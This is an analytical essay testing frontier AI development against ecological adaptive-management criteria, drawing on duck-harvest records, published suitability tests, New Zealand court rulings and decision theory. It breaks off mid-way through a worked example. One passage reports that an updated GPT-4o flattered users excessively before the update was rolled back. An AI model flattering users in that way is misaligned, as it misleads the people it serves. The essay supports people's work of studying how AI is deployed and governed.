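# Does frontier AI meet the conditions for adaptive management?

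## Adaptive management and how frontier AI is developed

Adaptive management is a way of managing a system that nobody fully understands. Managers state what they want, choose an action, predict its effects, watch what happens, and use the gap between prediction and result to choose the next action. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and rivers, and North American agencies have since applied it to hunting seasons and dam releases. It does not suit every problem. *Adaptive Management*, the US Department of the Interior's technical guide (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009), suggests that many of the method's failures may have less to do with the method itself than with the problems agencies applied it to.

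Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. This work resembles adaptive management in some ways: developers act under deep uncertainty, they test and monitor, and some describe their practice as learning from one release to the next. Whether the resemblance goes further depends on what adaptive management requires. Those requirements are easiest to see in a case that has run for thirty years.

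### Acting before the science is settled

A fisheries agency has to set a catch limit every year, whether or not its biologists agree on how the stock responds to fishing. It cannot wait for the research to finish, because the biologists can learn much of what they want to know only by observing how the stock responds to catch limits. C. S. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) and Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) developed a method for managing under these conditions. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, traces the reasoning back to fisheries science of the 1950s. He credits Holling, along with a 1978 paper by Walters and Ray Hilborn, with the name and the conceptual framework, and Walters's book with the fuller technical treatment. Holling, Walters and Hilborn proposed treating management decisions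 as experiments, provided that learning remains a means to good management rather than the purpose.

Adaptive management has a set-up phase and a repeating cycle. During set-up, managers and the people with a stake in the resource agree on a measurable objective and a short list of permitted actions. They also write down rival models, each based on a different hypothesis about how the system responds, and arrange the monitoring. In each cycle, managers pick the action that looks best given the state of the resource and their current confidence in each model. Each model predicts the result of that action. Managers then monitor the actual result, shift their confidence towards the models that predicted well, and use the revised confidence to choose the next action.

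Williams distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty that hinder management. The environment varies, as when a spring is unusually dry. Managers rely on imperfect surveys to observe the resource. They have only partial control over it, since a hunting rule does not determine exactly how many birds are killed. Finally, they may not know which causal relationships govern the system. Adaptive management is meant to reduce this last kind, called structural uncertainty.

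### One duck season

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting seasons this way since 1995. At first it focused mainly on the mid-continent mallard population, where the structural uncertainty consisted of two old disputes. The first was whether hunting mortality is "additive", meaning every duck shot is a loss on top of the natural ones, or "compensatory", meaning that up to some threshold fewer ducks die of other causes and the losses cancel. The second was whether reproduction falls strongly or weakly as the population grows. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives four models.

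Johnson's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2001 Duck Hunting Season* contains the records needed to follow one turn of the cycle. The objective was to maximise the total harvest over the long run, with a penalty for any season expected to leave fewer than 8.7 million mallards. The three permitted actions were called restrictive, moderate and liberal. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four migration corridors, they ranged from a 30-day season with a limit of three ducks a day to a 50-day season with a limit of five. Each of the four models started with a weight of 0.25, where a model's weight is the probability that it is the right one.

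In May 1995 the survey put the population at 9.3 million. At that size the optimal choice was a liberal season, however many prairie ponds the surveyors found (ponds matter because ducks breed on them). A year later the count was 8.9 million, and the weights changed by Bayes' theorem:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i L_i}{\sum_j p_j L_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the old weight of model $i$, $p_i'$ the new one, and $L_i$ the likelihood of the observed count if model $i$ is correct. The agency estimated each likelihood by running the model 10,000 times with random errors in the surveys and the harvest.

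| Deaths from hunting | Fall in reproduction with crowding | 1995 | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 0.25 | 0.65479 | 0.97466 |
| Additive | Weak | 0.25 | 0.34514 | 0.02532 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.25 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Since the four old weights were equal, the ratios between the new ones are simply ratios of likelihoods. The 1996 count was about 1.9 times as probable under the additive model with strong crowding effects as under the one with weak effects, and roughly ten thousand times as probable as under the compensatory model with strong effects. For the same season the compensatory models predict more surviving ducks, and the population had shrunk. A single count all but eliminated half of the hypotheses. (The value 0.00001 is a floor, which keeps any model from dropping out for good.)

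The new weights did not change the next season, because a liberal season was still optimal with 8.9 million mallards. They would have changed the decision in a worse year. With 6 million mallards and 3 million ponds, the season would have been liberal under the 1995 strategy and restrictive under the 1996 strategy. The objective was the same in both years and the permitted seasons were almost identical, so the difference comes from what the agency had learned, or believed it had learned.

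By 2001 the agency had grown suspicious of how fast it was learning. Johnson reports that the equation shared by all four models over-predicted the next year's population by about 25 per cent. A shared upward error favours whichever model predicts the fewest ducks. At the population sizes of those years, that was the additive model with strong crowding effects, which had received 97 per cent of the weight. The agency rebuilt the models, and *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions*, which announced the change, found much less evidence for additive mortality and for strong crowding effects. Five years later, Johnson and Boomer, in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2007 Hunting Season*, gave 90 per cent of the weight to weak crowding effects and called the evidence on additive mortality equivocal, at 60 per cent. They also cautioned that a model can predict well for reasons that have little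 to do with its biology.

The reweighting ranks only the hypotheses that managers included, so an error common to all of them can be mistaken for knowledge. To catch such an error, managers need a slower, outer loop in which they reconsider the objectives, the permitted actions and the models. Williams and Brown (2012), in *Adaptive Management*, a companion guide from the Interior Department, call the combination of the two loops "double-loop" learning. The duck programme has since revised its set-up again. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), a single population model, whose parameters staff re-estimate every year, has replaced the four weighted mallard models. The 2024 counts of 6.6 million mallards and 5.2 million ponds led to a liberal season for 2025.

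### Passive, active, and plain trial and error

The duck programme is passive. Each year managers choose the season that looks best under the models' current weights, and learning about the models is a by-product. In active adaptive management, managers choose some actions partly to test the rival hypotheses. They might set a season that looks slightly worse for this year's harvest because the models' predictions for it differ sharply, and next May's count would show which was closer. Johnson lists moving from passive to active management among the questions the programme's working group still had to discuss. Williams treats the difference as one of degree, depending on how much weight the objective gives to reducing uncertainty.

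Both forms differ from trial and error, which Williams sums up as trying something and, if it fails, trying something else. Suppose a forester thins a stand, dislikes the result and switches to clear-cutting. She knows that thinning disappointed her once but not why, because she never wrote down what she expected or which assumption the result would count against. The failure may have been due more to a drought than to the thinning. Williams and colleagues complain that many agencies believe they are practising adaptive management when they only monitor and occasionally change course. Such agencies lack a prediction that is stated in advance and tied to a hypothesis.

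### Frontier AI in the same terms

No one has the authority over frontier AI that the Fish and Wildlife Service has over the duck season. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek, each decide what to train and who can use it, and none can decide for its competitors. Governments set some outer limits. The United States does share its ducks with Canada, so Johnson had to assume a Canadian harvest rate for years in which the United States closed its season, with no assurance that Canada would close too. But within the United States, the Service sets the framework for everyone.

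A developer manages an AI model and the ways people use it. The model consists of billions of numbers set during training, which engineers call parameters or weights (unrelated to the weights on the duck models). The analogy is already strained, because a developer builds the model it manages and replaces it, often within months. Williams describes a related difficulty in ecology, where a changing climate alters the processes that managers are trying to learn about. Developers face a similar and probably harder problem in judging whether lessons from one model carry over to a more capable successor.

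A developer's actions include starting a training run, adding safety training, filtering requests, letting a model use software tools, opening access to more customers and withdrawing a product. Before release, the developer monitors the model by testing its capabilities and behaviour and by "red-teaming", in which testers try to get past the safeguards. After release, it monitors usage logs and reports from users and outside researchers.

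The objective and the rival models are harder to find. Developers pursue revenue, scientific standing and safety at once, but unlike the duck managers, they have no published formula for trading these off. Some developers make quantitative predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting the finished model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Equally precise forecasts of conduct, such as whether a new model will deceive its users or help an attacker, are much rarer, though most of the worry is about conduct.

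The AI industry's closest practice to the adaptive cycle is iterative deployment, in which developers release systems in steps and use what they learn from each release in the next. OpenAI did this early on with GPT-2, a text generator that it published in four successively larger versions between February and November 2019 while watching for misuse. It has since defended the general practice by arguing that society adjusts better to a series of steps than to one large change. A developer that releases a system because it seems ready, and learns from what happens, is practising at most passive adaptive management, as defined above. If it made no prediction beforehand, its approach is closer to trial and error.

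### Three kinds of decision

"Releasing AI" covers decisions that differ a great deal in what can be taken back, and OpenAI alone supplies an example of each.

A deployment change, such as an update, a wider rollout or a new permission, affects a model that the developer still hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and restored the earlier version within days.

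When a developer releases a model's weights, it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can then copy and run the model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. The company can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies.

A capability step is a decision to train or run a system markedly more capable than any before it. OpenAI took such a step inside the company months before the public could use the result. It announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, with results in mathematics and programming well ahead of its earlier models, but did not release it to the public until April 2025. Any danger that arises from running such a system, rather than from selling access to it, begins before the company has released anything it could withdraw.

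### The conditions

Published accounts differ in detail on when adaptive management is suitable, but five conditions cover most of what is relevant to AI. First, the uncertainty must be reducible, meaning that feasible observation can shrink it in time to change a decision. Second, harm from a wrong action must be reversible enough that managers can stop and repair it before it becomes permanent. Third, the managers' actions must reach the system and largely determine what it does. Fourth, managers must have room to experiment by trying different actions and comparing the results. Fifth, the institutions in charge must be committed to acting on what they find, even when it is unwelcome.

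Even a well-regarded programme may meet a condition only in part. Ducks Unlimited, a wetlands conservation group, reported in its outlook for coming seasons that biologists think water on the prairies affects yearly changes in duck numbers far more than current harvests do. The Fish and Wildlife Service sets the hunting seasons but can't control the rain. It can still manage adaptively, because a bad guess would lose only some ducks and the next count is in May.

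Others have already applied environmental ideas to AI, though mostly the related idea of adaptive governance, which is about changing rules and institutions as circumstances change. Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim's *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) argues that rules for generative AI should evolve with the technology instead of being fixed in legislation, and it assigns roles in that process to the various parties. It acknowledges that governing adaptively risks thin oversight, uncertainty for those under the rules, and industry capture of regulators. Whether AI's harms can be undone and its uncertainties reduced in time for this approach to work is a separate question. The paper's case rests mainly on how fast the technology changes, which is a good reason to want adaptable rules but also leaves less time to learn from one action before taking the next. No published work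 has turned up that tests frontier AI against each of the five conditions, so the test has to draw on both the environmental and the AI literature.

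## Published tests for when adaptive management is suitable

Three published tests cover most of what ecologists, officials and judges have said about when managers should use adaptive management. Three decision scientists wrote one for managers choosing among projects, the US Interior Department wrote one for its own agencies, and New Zealand's Supreme Court set one out in a dispute over salmon farms. The tests have much in common, but they differ on how strictly to apply their conditions and on what to do about a possible but unlikely disaster.

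### Fifteen questions and four cases

*Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, 2006) proposes 15 questions for managers to ask before they start. The questions fall into four groups.

Three questions concern scale. Will verified results arrive in time for the decisions that depend on them? Can managers work on part of a large or complicated problem and scale up what they learn? Does the design account for background trends and the combined effects of other human activity in the area? A longer trial costs more and leaves more time for unrelated events to distort the comparison.

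Four questions concern uncertainty. Has the team narrowed the trial to the uncertainties most likely to influence a decision? Are there profound structural uncertainties, and if so, how will managers handle surprises? How would rare chance events affect the results? If confidence in the design is low, can expert judgement or another technique help? Enthusiasts for adaptive management welcome surprises as the best chance to learn, but Gregory and colleagues doubt that people planning around an at-risk species would accept an experiment whose surprises might harm it. Gregory and colleagues want managers to have some confidence, before they begin, that both the ecosystem and the community can absorb a bad result.

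Another four questions deal with costs, benefits and risks. Can managers explain all three to everyone with a stake? Will the information predict outcomes well enough to make a difference to managers? Does the plan serve the goals of people other than scientists? Can stopping rules and clear thresholds limit the risk of failure to both species and institutions?

The last four questions are about support. Do leaders back the approach, and will stakeholders see it as a good way to deal with uncertainty? Do managers have enough flexibility and continuity to act on new information? Does the trial involve a "taboo trade-off", a sacrifice that some people refuse to weigh against anything else? Does the agency have analysts who can design and evaluate the work?

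Gregory and colleagues apply the questions to four hypothetical cases modelled on real ones. The easiest is a field test of fertilizers on tree seedlings. Foresters can assign treatments to plots at random, repeat them, and see the response in two or three years. Nobody objects to the test. Active adaptive management faces no serious obstacle here if staff have the time and the effect is large enough to justify the expense.

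A harder case is a river with two endangered kinds of salmon below a hydroelectric dam. Managers could test three or four water flows for up to four years each, a trial of 12 to 16 years, and repeating it would double that. They could set rules for stopping early if the first flow or two gave a clear enough answer, but they would still be experimenting on endangered fish. Gregory and colleagues therefore recommend passive adaptive management for the dam, with a best-guess flow, stated hypotheses and triggers fixed in advance. They would keep active experiments for smaller questions, such as how logging affects the water in matched pairs of side valleys.

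The least suitable case is a regional plan for where to put nature reserves, farms and forests as the climate changes. Wildlife may take several decades to respond, and no comparable second region exists. The plan's scale alone rules out active adaptive management, and even the passive form would face significant challenges.

### Waiting for a fire

The wildfire case is difficult for another reason: managers can learn whether their treatments reduce damage only when a wildfire occurs. A community at the edge of a forest wants to know whether thinning the trees, clearing fuel by machine or burning the undergrowth on purpose will protect it. Managers can design a good experiment and measure how much fuel each treatment leaves, but ten years without a wildfire are no evidence that the treatments work. A wildfire might come halfway through the programme, fifty years afterwards or never. It might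 cross some treated areas and miss others, and it might burn along the ground or through the crowns.

A hypothetical example shows how slow this can be. Suppose managers treat ten plots and leave ten untreated, and each plot has a 1 per cent chance of burning in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years they should expect about two fires. The chance that at least one treated plot and at least one untreated plot burn is roughly 40 per cent, and even then the fires may have burned in very different winds, which would make them hard to compare.

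A longer trial would include more fires, but it would cost more and allow more time for other things to change. The trial would also knowingly leave some communities at greater risk than others. Gregory and colleagues expect that objections from elected officials and residents would usually lead to a trial too weak to show much. They conclude that active adaptive management is unrealistic as an overall framework here. Passive adaptive management might still be worthwhile, because managers who write down their hypotheses know what to monitor and what to look for when a fire occurs.

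### The Interior Department's conditions and key

The Interior Department's guide lists similar conditions, two of which are overarching. Managers must have a mandate to act despite uncertainty, since without one they will wait for more information or do nothing. The institution must also have the capacity and commitment to keep the programme going until the early investment produces benefits.

Six more follow from the method itself:

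- Managers have a real choice among feasible actions with different effects.
- They have an opportunity to apply what they learn.
- They can state clear and measurable objectives.
- The value of information is high, so that better understanding could change the choice.
- They can express their uncertainty as competing models with testable predictions.
- They can set up monitoring that is likely to reduce the uncertainty.

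The guide then lists five limitations, any one of which is supposed to rule out adaptive management: the decision happens only once, monitoring cannot provide useful information, people cannot resolve their conflicts over objectives or options, the manager's actions do not substantially influence the outcome, and the risks of learning by acting are too high.

The example for the once-only limitation is the removal of a dam on a large river. An agency can do that only once, so nothing it learns afterwards can improve the decision. But if the agency manages a watershed with many dams, removing one can inform what it does about the next. This works only if the dams are similar enough for the lesson to carry over, and if the first removal leaves the rest of the watershed worth managing, which it might not if it wiped out the only salmon run.

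The example of lack of influence is an agency with a relatively small area surrounded by private land, where the effects of the neighbours' actions may outweigh those of its own. The agency may be unable to get the result it wants even when it knows how, and it will struggle to learn how because it cannot tell its own effects from its neighbours'.

The department also condensed its advice into a one-page *Problem-Scoping Key for Adaptive Management*, which has nine yes-or-no questions:

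1. Is there a management decision to make?
2. Can stakeholders take part?
3. Can managers state their objectives explicitly?
4. Does uncertainty about the effects of management complicate the decision?
5. Can models represent the resource and the effects of managing it?
6. Can monitoring inform the decision?
7. Can managers measure progress towards the objectives?
8. Can they adjust their actions in response to what they learn?
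9. Does the whole process comply with the law?

The basic conditions are met if all nine answers are "yes", and a single "no" means that some other approach is probably more appropriate. But no question in the key covers how bad the worst outcome could be, or whether the manager's actions outweigh everyone else's. The agency surrounded by private land could plausibly answer "yes" to all nine, so a careful manager also needs the list of limitations.

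### Salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds

The New Zealand test arose from an application for nine new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sheltered sea inlets. Salmon excrete much of the nitrogen in their feed, and extra nitrogen makes algae grow. A board of inquiry accepted that enough nitrogen could push the Sounds into a different biological state, which would be an "ecological disaster". It still approved four of the farms, subject to adaptive management. A group called Sustain Our Sounds appealed, objecting that nobody had adequate baseline data on water quality or had modelled the highest feed levels the farms might reach.

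In *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Zealand dismissed the appeal over the three salmon farms still at issue. National coastal policy requires a precautionary approach when the effects of an activity are uncertain but could be seriously harmful. The court therefore had to decide when adaptive management meets that requirement and when the activity must be prohibited until more is known.

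Under the court's threshold test, adaptive management can be considered only if there is enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that it will sufficiently reduce the uncertainty and adequately manage any remaining risk. The court borrowed an Australian judge's remark that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. The salmon company met the threshold because its modelling showed that the initial feed levels would not compromise water quality, and because most of the experts thought a change of biological state unlikely.

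Past the threshold, decision-makers weigh four factors:

- the extent of the environmental risk, including how grave the consequences would be;
- the importance of the activity;
- the degree of uncertainty;
- how far adaptive management will diminish the risk and the uncertainty.

The court called the last of these the vital part of the test. To assess it, the judges adopted the board of inquiry's four criteria for an adequate regime, though they endorsed them only "at least in this case". Baseline information must be good, and monitoring must be effective and use appropriate indicators. Thresholds must trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging, and it must be possible to remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

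The consent for the farm at Waitata is an example of such a regime. Before the company can install anything, an independent person must collect baseline data, a panel of reviewers must assess them, and the local council must approve the report. The farm then starts with at most 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. The company can raise the limit by up to 1,000 tonnes at a time, to a ceiling of 6,000, but only if the farm has spent at least three years at the current level and met its environmental standards. Reaching the ceiling would take at least nine years. If the seabed becomes too enriched, the company must cut the feed or, in serious cases, take fish out.

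In three places the court was more lenient than its test might suggest. All the experts agreed that baseline information on water quality was lacking, but the judges accepted a promise to collect it before stocking the farms. *Case Note for Advisory Panel*, a summary of the judgment on the website of New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, lists baseline information as not present in the case. The group doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work in practice, and the court replied that the board made no legal error by relying on their proper implementation. The board made no explicit finding on reversibility, but the court treated one as implicit in the board's acceptance of the conditions. The appeal was confined to questions of law, so the judgment is better evidence of what a sound regime should contain than of whether this one would protect the Sounds.

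### A later case and a statutory ban

In *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered a company's plan to mine up to 50 million tonnes of seabed a year for iron and return about nine-tenths of it to the sea. The court did not apply the four factors from the salmon case, because the statute for waters more than 12 nautical miles from shore forbids adaptive management in consents for marine discharges. The statute defines adaptive management to include starting an activity on a small scale or for a short period to monitor its effects, which is close to what the salmon farms were allowed to do.

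Environmental groups drew on the salmon judgment to argue that the mining conditions amounted to adaptive management. The court disagreed, because the conditions required the company to change its operations to stay within fixed limits, but monitoring results would not change those limits. On this view, a factory that turns down a machine to meet an emissions cap is complying with its permit. Adaptive management would mean revising the cap based on the emissions' observed effects.

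The mining consents failed anyway. All five judges found that the committee that granted them had failed to favour caution, which the statute required because so little was known about the effects on seabirds and marine mammals. Three of them added that collecting the missing information after the grant had deprived the public of a hearing on a fundamental part of the application. One of the three, Justice Glazebrook, had written the salmon judgment, which accepted a similar delay under a different statute. The later case did not overturn the salmon test, but it shows that a legislature can rule out adaptive management for a whole class of activities and that a promise to monitor will not always make up for missing evidence.

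### How the five conditions map onto the tests

| Condition | Gregory and colleagues | Interior Department | Supreme Court of New Zealand (salmon case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible uncertainty | Results in time for decisions; no dependence on rare chance events; effects large enough to matter | High value of information; testable models; informative monitoring | Evidential threshold; degree of uncertainty; baseline and monitoring |
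| Reversibility | Stopping rules and thresholds; a plan for surprises | Decisions that managers can revisit; tolerable worst case | Gravity of the harm; triggers; remedy before irreversibility |
| Controllability | Allowance for outside trends and cumulative effects | Actions that substantially influence the outcome | No separate factor; power to cut feed or remove fish |
| Room to experiment | Smaller trials that scale up; no taboo trade-offs | Real choice among different actions; repeated decisions | Staged increases in feed |
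| Institutional commitment | Leadership, flexibility and analytical skill | Stable support and funding; freedom to adjust | Independent reports, outside review and council approval |

The match is inexact in places. Reversibility covers both whether managers can revisit a decision and whether anyone can undo the harm, which the Interior Department treats separately. For example, a manager may be free to close a fishery at any time but unable to restore the fish population.

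Some requirements do not have a separate row in the table. The Interior Department requires an agreed objective, because without one nobody can judge whether an action succeeded. Gregory and colleagues want plans to address stakeholders' multiple objectives. The New Zealand court considers how important the activity is, so a more valuable project may justify a greater risk.

### Gates and matters of degree

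The Interior Department's key requires a project to meet every condition. Gregory and colleagues instead rate each aspect of a problem as not difficult, an acceptable challenge, or a significant challenge. They set no score at which a project fails. A poor rating may lead managers to choose passive adaptive management, shrink the trial or add a stopping rule. The New Zealand court combines the two approaches by first applying a condition that must be met and then weighing a set of factors.

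The difference comes partly from the kind of condition being tested. Managers who cannot change their actions in response to results are not doing adaptive management, so a pass-or-fail test makes sense for that condition. Spatial scale, cost and the precision of monitoring vary continuously, so a strict "yes" or "no" discards useful information. A strict pass-or-fail test of control might have excluded even the duck programme.

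Weighing has its own danger, because strength in one condition cannot always make up for weakness in another. The court's four marks work as a chain. Managers must know the starting state, notice the change, act on it and still have time to repair the damage. Put as a rough inequality,

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{permanent}}$$

where the terms are the time needed to notice a harm, the time needed to stop and repair it, and the time it takes to become permanent. A yearly report may be quite good enough for enrichment that builds up over a decade. For a harm that becomes permanent in six months, a more accurate yearly report would be no help.

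The judges in the mining case recognised that reversibility is a matter of degree. The majority accepted that a company might remedy some harm to the sea, but only within a reasonable time. Glazebrook reasoned that this time has to include the years of damage before recovery begins as well as the recovery itself. The mining consents were to run for 35 years, so an assurance that the seabed would recover after mining stopped still allowed for decades of damage.

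### Grave but unlikely harm

The tests differ most in how they treat catastrophic risk. In the salmon judgment, the Supreme Court of New Zealand said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of less serious harm may still allow it. The court gave no figure for "small". The salmon farms passed the court's test even though the worst outcome was grave, because the experts thought that outcome unlikely and the conditions would fill the gaps in knowledge before the company stocked the farms or increased the feed.

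Earlier courts had set different thresholds for adaptive management. The New Zealand judges read a 2010 Australian decision on logging in old-growth forest as requiring proof that a threat was negligible before anyone could consider adaptive management, though they doubted that this was meant as a general rule. In 2003, New Zealand's Environment Court allowed a small mussel farm in prime habitat for Hector's dolphin. It reasoned that serious undetected harm was improbable, and that conditions could limit and quickly reverse any harm that appeared.

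The Interior Department's guide is less definite about risk. It lists excessive risk, such as extinction, among the limitations that rule out adaptive management, but it also advises managers not to dismiss the method automatically, even for rare or fragile resources. It says they can set thresholds that prevent the worst case, or give bad outcomes a very high penalty when they compare actions. It also says they should consider what would happen if they did nothing, since the status quo may be just as dangerous.

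Gregory and colleagues make the same point about a species already close to extinction. When the species will likely be lost anyway, an experiment with an uncertain outcome may be the safer choice. They add that the public may disagree, and may blame the experiment if the population keeps shrinking.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what would happen without the project or experiment. Refusing a salmon farm leaves the Sounds roughly as they were, so the farm's small chance of disaster is an added risk. When a population is already collapsing, an experiment with the same small chance of disaster may be an improvement, because the collapse would continue without it. The court and the Interior Department still disagree about how to treat a catastrophic risk that an optional project would add. The court would sometimes rule out adaptive management, whereas the Interior Department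 leaves room for a cautious version of it. Neither explains how to estimate a small probability when the uncertainty is structural, which is when the estimate is least reliable.

### Are the lists too strict?

Lucy Rist and colleagues argue in *A new paradigm for adaptive management* (2013) that much of the pessimism about the method is unwarranted. They see no categorical limits to its appropriate use, and argue that the boundaries depend on how managers conceive the problem and what resources they have. Rist and colleagues treat whether adaptive management is appropriate, whether it is feasible and whether it succeeds as separate questions, and they object to blaming the method for failures caused by the surrounding politics and institutions.

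The other tests lend this some support. An agency can remove a particular dam only once, but dam removal becomes a suitable case when there are many dams. Gregory and colleagues object to reserving the method for small, simple problems, because managers often need the most help with large, messy ones. Their own solution for the salmon river is to separate out a part that they can study. Even the wildfire problem becomes easier if managers pool results from a whole continent, because some treated forest burns there every year.

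But redefining a problem can also replace it with an easier one. An experiment on side valleys may teach managers a great deal about logging without showing them how much water to release from the dam. Managers can pool data on fires because there are many forests, but they could not do the same for an event that strikes the whole system at once, however much money they had. Better resources would not bring back an extinct species either. Gregory and colleagues say that outside influences and rare triggering events can be unsolvable problems, and Rist and colleagues' argument does not remove that difficulty.

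Rist and colleagues separate the method from the setting in which it is used. This helps when reviewing a failed programme, because a loss of funding halfway through is little evidence of whether the programme's hypotheses were testable. It helps less when deciding whether to rely on adaptive management next year. That decision depends on whether a particular agency, given its budget and rivals, will act on bad news, not just on whether the method could work in better hands. They make a good case against ruling out whole classes of problem because they are big or complicated, but they do not show that managers can do without timely evidence, effective control or a way to recover from serious mistakes.

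## What decision theory says about learning from risky actions

Ecologists, officials and judges all want the information from a trial to be worth its risks, but their tests leave the comparison to judgement. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can make the comparison explicit. It also shows how much depends on whether developers can practise for their most dangerous decision on less dangerous ones, a question on which people who work on AI disagree.

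### The value of information

Information is valuable to a manager when it could change what she does. Suppose she has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the true state of the world, $\theta$, and $U(a,\theta)$ measures how good the outcome would be. If she acts now, she picks the action with the highest expected outcome. If she first sees a signal $y$, such as a survey count or a test result, she can pick the best action for that signal. The value of information is the expected improvement:

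$$\text{VOI} = E_y\Big[\max_a E[U(a,\theta)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a E[U(a,\theta)]$$

The first term averages over all the signals she might see, because she doesn't yet know which one she will get. Free information can't have a negative value, since she could always ignore it. Its value is zero when the same action is best whatever signal she sees.

Even very informative data can be worth little to a particular decision. The 1996 mallard count changed the ranking of the models but not the next hunting season. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus cites Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters's observation that in fisheries one policy often does well whichever model is correct, so better information would bring only minor gains.

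The formula leaves out the resources needed to get the signal and any harm done in getting it. In adaptive management, the manager gets the signal by acting, and the action may do damage before she has learned anything from it.

### Learning against immediate return

Walters described a trade-off between learning and immediate return. Every action brings some return now, and it also affects what managers will know when they next choose. A standard way to write this is

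$$V(b) = \max_a \big\{\, r(b,a) + \delta\, E[\,V(b') \mid b,a\,] \,\big\}$$

where $b$ stands for the current state of the resource and the managers' confidence in each model, $r$ is the immediate return, $b'$ is the state and the confidence after the next round of monitoring, and $\delta$ discounts the future. In these terms, a passive manager plans as if her confidence in the models would stay where it is, while an active one accepts a lower $r$ if the gain in the second term is larger.

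The future benefit of learning is often smaller than enthusiasts for experiments hope, partly because learning may be slow. Doremus reports that scientists working on Chesapeake Bay told a review panel they would need at least nine years to recognise how changes in farming affect the water. A benefit that arrives in nine years is worth 77 per cent of its face value at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and 42 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. Doremus also cites work by Walters and Roger Green which found that managing in order to learn rarely looks worthwhile at high discount rates.

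Learning can also require extreme actions. In 1996 researchers showed that managers of the duck programme could learn faster by deliberately varying the harvest, but that the most informative strategy was also the most extreme. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because the most direct way to learn what a model will do with unrestricted access to a company's computers is to give it that access.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

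Two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, analysed waiting as another way to learn. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or next. If it waits, it can still flood the valley next year, but if it floods the valley now and then learns that the valley was worth more intact, it cannot undo the decision. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and waiting will therefore build too readily, because she leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, which economists call option value. In the simplest case, with two periods and an all-or-nothing choice, option value equals the value of the information that will arrive while the valley is still intact.

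Business investment has the same structure. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) points out that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest but can often delay investing, which makes these investments especially sensitive to risk.

The case for delay is weaker when the choice is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The effect does hold if information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility.

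The more important assumption for adaptive management is that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. This holds for the valley, where a year's delay brings a year of new studies. Delaying the opening of a fishery by a year brings much less information, because much of the evidence comes only from fishing.

While an AI company holds back a larger system, its researchers and outsiders can keep studying existing smaller models, but they cannot observe the larger system's behavior without running it. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the missing knowledge those models can supply and on what the company and the public lose in the meantime.

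### Estimating the prospects for learning first

Doremus argues that managers should analyse the prospects for learning before they adopt adaptive management. She sets aside worries about agencies that lack the will or the legal freedom to change course, and assumes that managers pursue their goals in good faith. If even these managers could not learn enough in time, the other worries do not matter. Finding that they could learn enough shows only that adaptive management could work in the best case.

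She lists three prerequisites: a gap in knowledge that matters to the choice, a realistic prospect of filling it soon enough to be useful to managers, and an opportunity to adjust the first decision afterwards. She thinks the gap is nearly always there. The prospect of filling it is harder to establish, because managers turn to adaptive management when they know little, and so have weak grounds for thinking they will learn fast enough to correct their mistakes.

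What managers can learn depends on why they are ignorant. They can measure how California's rainfall is changing, but it varies so much from year to year that a clear pattern may take many years to appear. Causes are harder to establish. After managers of the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River released experimental floods, the population of a native fish, the humpback chub, partly recovered, but so much else was changing that they could not confidently attribute the recovery to the floods. Sometimes nobody thinks to ask the right question. Regulators protected the marbled murrelet, a small Pacific seabird, by restricting logging where it nests, and only later did researchers find signs that its food supply had also deteriorated.

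Doremus recommends an analysis that starts with goals, which she thinks legislatures and the public should set, and measures of success. Managers then describe the system in a model that includes their rival hypotheses. They use it to estimate how much learning would improve their decisions, and compare that benefit with the cost. She doesn't expect precise numbers. When the resources are valuable or the disputes bitter, she wants outside experts to review the work, preferably a committee that managers must appear before every year.

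She also suggests simulating a risky experiment under each hypothesis before running it, and deciding in advance when it must end, as doctors do in clinical trials. An AI developer could do the same before a capability step by writing down what it expects the new system to do, which results would stop the project, and, most importantly, how likely its tests are to produce those results if something is wrong.

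### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has a new AI system that is unsafe with probability 0.1. The developer can deploy it fully, hold it back, or run a limited trial and then deploy it fully unless the trial reveals a problem. Full deployment has a payoff of 100 if the system is safe and $-L$ if it is unsafe. The trial reduces the payoff by 5, and by another 10 if the system is unsafe and the developer catches the problem.

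| Choice | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full use now | 100 | $-L$ |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Trial first | 95 | $-15$ if caught in time, $-5-L$ if not |

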